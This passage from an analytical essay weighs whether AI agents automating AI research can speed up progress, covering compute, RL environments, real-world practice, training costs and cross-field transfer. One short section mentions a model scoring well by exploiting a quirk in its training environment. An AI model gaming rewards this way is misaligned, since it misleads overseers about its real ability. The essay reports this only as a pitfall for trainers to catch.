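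The compute gap may be smaller than he thinks. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Mythos was one of them, its training used less than 333 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and software accounts for more of the difference between the two models.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect smaller gains from software when compute is fixed. It reports that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that help more as training gets larger. Innovations that work equally well at any scale together produced less than a tenfold gain, under 10% of the total improvement. So some apparent algorithmic progress happened because companies kept buying more compute.

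The disagreement greatly affects how much compute Greenblatt's eight years of software progress would be equivalent to. Patel and Han cite an estimate that pre-training efficiency triples each year, which over eight years would be equivalent to about 6,600 times as much compute. The efficiency of their own small models rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, which would be equivalent to only 37 times as much. The true rate at a fixed scale could lie outside this range, since the small experiment left out many improvements and the estimate of 3 is very uncertain.

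The benefit of better environments may also depend on scale. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so a weak model can't benefit from the hard tasks that would improve a strong one. Millidge thinks RL began to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed occasionally. Greenblatt suspects that careful RL could have produced interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3, but that researchers took years to get the details right. If Greenblatt is right, researchers could have made much better use of the compute they had, and more skilled labour would have helped.

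Zvi reports that METR found no sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would significantly limit progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information. Anthropic also expects to keep adding compute, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if compute stayed fixed.

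### Practice in AI research itself

The one-third limit would matter much less if agents could build environments that made their successors better at the other two-thirds of AI research. Greenblatt thinks this is feasible because AI research gives frequent feedback. A researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can see when the work is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up instead of interfering with each other.

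He suggests turning agents' real work into practice for the next model. An agent that discovers a useful training method while working leaves a record of the experiment, which the company could convert into a training environment. Most of the practice would use small models, and some would involve short additional training of larger ones.

Patel gave the example of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and compute. They were extremely useful to OpenAI, but an agent rewarded for speeding up a tiny training run has no obvious reason to look for them. Greenblatt doubts that AI research depends on many ideas as deep as those in mathematics. He worries more about big decisions, such as what to include in a company's largest training run, because there are few chances to practise them and each attempt is expensive. Developers could make more of their decisions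 at a smaller scale, but they would then need to know which results still hold for large models.

### Fields where practice requires the real world

Most work lacks the advantages of AI research. Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce expertise in other fields, because models get good at what they practise and most kinds of practice exist only in the real world. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to a start-up's second major round of funding. The internet has plenty of advice on how to raise money, but no record of each step and its result. Reed compares training on that advice to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

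Reed answers the common objection that future models will need far less data by arguing that even an enormous improvement doesn't help when there's no data at all. He responds similarly to proposals for AI that learns on the job, arguing that researchers would need a varied supply of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

He is also sceptical of simulation. A new product's success depends on what millions of people decide to buy, and they may not know until they see it. An agent in a data centre can invent customers, but it can't check whether real ones would behave the same way. Reed spends weeks planning for a 12-hour board game, and says his plans are useless about five minutes after he meets real opponents.

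Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the way RL works. He says a field has to be easy to check and also "grindable", which means that a developer can run many attempts from the same starting point. No developer can have 64 copies of a model run the same company for a year, see which did best and reset the market. Even if the year-end profit is clear, the developer has only one attempt to learn from.

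Simulation can still help an AI learn more from a small amount of real experience. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing program. With two hours of practice on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. It can do this because the game follows fixed rules that it can learn by observation, whereas customers and voters are much less predictable.

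Reed's argument is strongest against a loop that runs entirely inside a data centre, but AI companies don't work that way. They release models constantly, and DeepSeek already turns failures on its employees' real tasks into environments. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and considers it a waste that models learn so little from this work. If companies could use more of that experience, the loop would extend into more fields as fast as customers adopted the models and agreed to share their data.

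### Who would know what to teach?

An agent also needs to know a field well enough to choose useful lessons, as one respondent told Nesov. Some skills for running RL apply in every field, such as choosing training settings or noticing that a run has become unstable. Others don't, and the respondent's example was noticing when a model scores well because of a quirk in the environment. For example, someone who has never worked in insurance might not realise that a simulated claims office rewards a habit that would fail in a real one.

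The respondent expected AI companies to keep training models on one skill after another. Millidge sees the need for so much specialised training as a sign that current models lack a crucial ability to learn, and so expects human-level AI somewhat later.

A reader of Millidge's essay replied that companies might not need that ability. A company could keep finding valuable skills its models lack, building environments to teach those skills, and adding the environments to the next training run. The reader thought this could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learned as efficiently as people, and wondered what it would cost to give every major job the attention that coding gets.

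Mercor's training run in corporate law cost about $3.6 million for tasks and $500,000 for compute. As a very rough estimate, repeating it for 800 occupations would cost $3.3 billion. But the model still scored only 26.6%, so each occupation might need more training. With ten times as many tasks and ten times the compute, the total would be $33 billion. If agents cut the price of the tasks by 90%, it would fall to about $7 billion, more than half of it for compute.

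A large AI company could afford that, and cheaper environments would make it worthwhile to train models for many smaller professions. But the calculation assumes that someone can write good tasks for every occupation and that ten times the practice is enough. For work that requires real customers or years of waiting, missing information would be a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Lossy self-improvement

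Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects the loop to work but to lose much of its effect. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. That would mean each round of the loop adds about as much as the last one instead of more.

Part of the loss comes from measuring the wrong thing. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but a better number doesn't always make the model more useful. A general-purpose model has to improve at many skills at once without getting worse at others. Lambert says that more than 90% of the challenge in late-stage training is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. Qu and colleagues' system, for example, became better at short factual questions but much worse at science and terminal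 work.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who goes from working alone to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Another agent could assign the work instead, but copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas. Liu and colleagues' environment designer needed outside documents to keep from repeating itself, so some of this loss seems avoidable.

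The remaining source of friction Lambert describes is within the company. People have to decide which projects get scarce compute, and they won't let agents spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision.

He expected rapid progress in 2026, so METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't contradict him. Agents may have sped up research by doing the easiest work first, in which case the effect should fade. METR saw no strong diminishing returns by October 2026, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell a lasting acceleration from a large one-off gain.

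### Does practice on code and mathematics transfer?

Greenblatt thinks models will learn many skills that nobody trains them on directly. He suspects that most of Mythos's training environments look very different from the work its users give it, yet it does that work well. Companies could train future models in thousands of environments where the model has to work out an unfamiliar situation, learn from feedback and avoid expensive mistakes. It could then learn to be an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC in much the way a new employee does, even if it had never seen a simulated chip factory.

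His main example of this ability is how fast agents learn a large codebase. He says a current model can understand one in about an hour as well as a person might after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet perhaps understood a codebase as well as a person does on their first day. But companies train models most on programming, so one would expect the best results there.

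Patel replied that intelligent people are often ineffective in fields they don't know, and that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt agreed that the graduate would need time to prepare, but thought a quick learner could pick up most fields because most aren't very deep.

The training experiments provide evidence of some transfer between related tasks. Liu and colleagues' model trained on small Python games and improved on outside tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Mercor's model trained on corporate law and improved on other professional work. However, one of Gandhi and colleagues' models gained 43 points on tasks from its own generator but only about one point on terminal tasks written by people. Since transfer can fail even between two sets of terminal tasks, gains in programming may not extend to politics.

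As broader evidence, Greenblatt notes that models have also improved in fields where their work is hard to check, such as essay writing. He struggles to name one where Mythos isn't much better than GPT-4. That comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training on code and mathematics, because Mythos also had far more compute and better pre-training data, and companies pay professionals to write rubrics for many of these fields. METR's November tests suggest that transfer to judgement is still limited, since models with excellent coding skills failed to design a single evaluation that METR considered useful.

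In the discussion of Greenblatt's earlier post, one commenter cited an experiment in which RL made a model better at writing fiction. Readers preferred the trained model's chapters to those of the original model 64.7% of the time. Another commenter objected that the model had been trained on fiction, so the result showed that RL can work on tasks without an exact answer but didn't show that skill in one field carries over to another.

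Reed thinks AI companies would have published convincing evidence of broad transfer by now if they had it. Their silence is weak evidence against such transfer, because they keep most details of their training secret. A company could run a fairly simple test by giving one of two copies of a model extra RL on code and mathematics alone, then having professionals compare the copies on work such as negotiating or managing a project.

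Until someone publishes such a test, the safest guess is that the loop's effect on each field depends on how easily a developer can grade and repeat the work:

| Field | Source of the grade | Can a developer repeat the attempt? | Likely effect of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | Tests and proof checkers | Yes | Large |
| Small AI experiments | Measured speed or accuracy | Yes, at some cost in compute | Large |
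| Websites and office programs | The state of a simulated application | Yes, with a faithful copy | Large once agents can build the copies |
| Legal memos and slide decks | Experts' rubrics and judging models | Yes | Moderate, limited by the quality of the rubrics |
| Running a business or a campaign | Results months or years later | No | Small without strong transfer or real experience |

Even a loop that worked only in the fields at the top of this table could change a great deal. Greenblatt argues that AI wouldn't need to be good at politics to transform the world if it were good enough at designing chips, factories and robots. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with no idea how Parliament works, but with steamships and machine guns. After the interview, he wrote that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that such a speed-up was plausible. Reed's problem would still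 partly apply to chips and robots, because a new factory takes years to build and a simulation can't reveal every fault in it.
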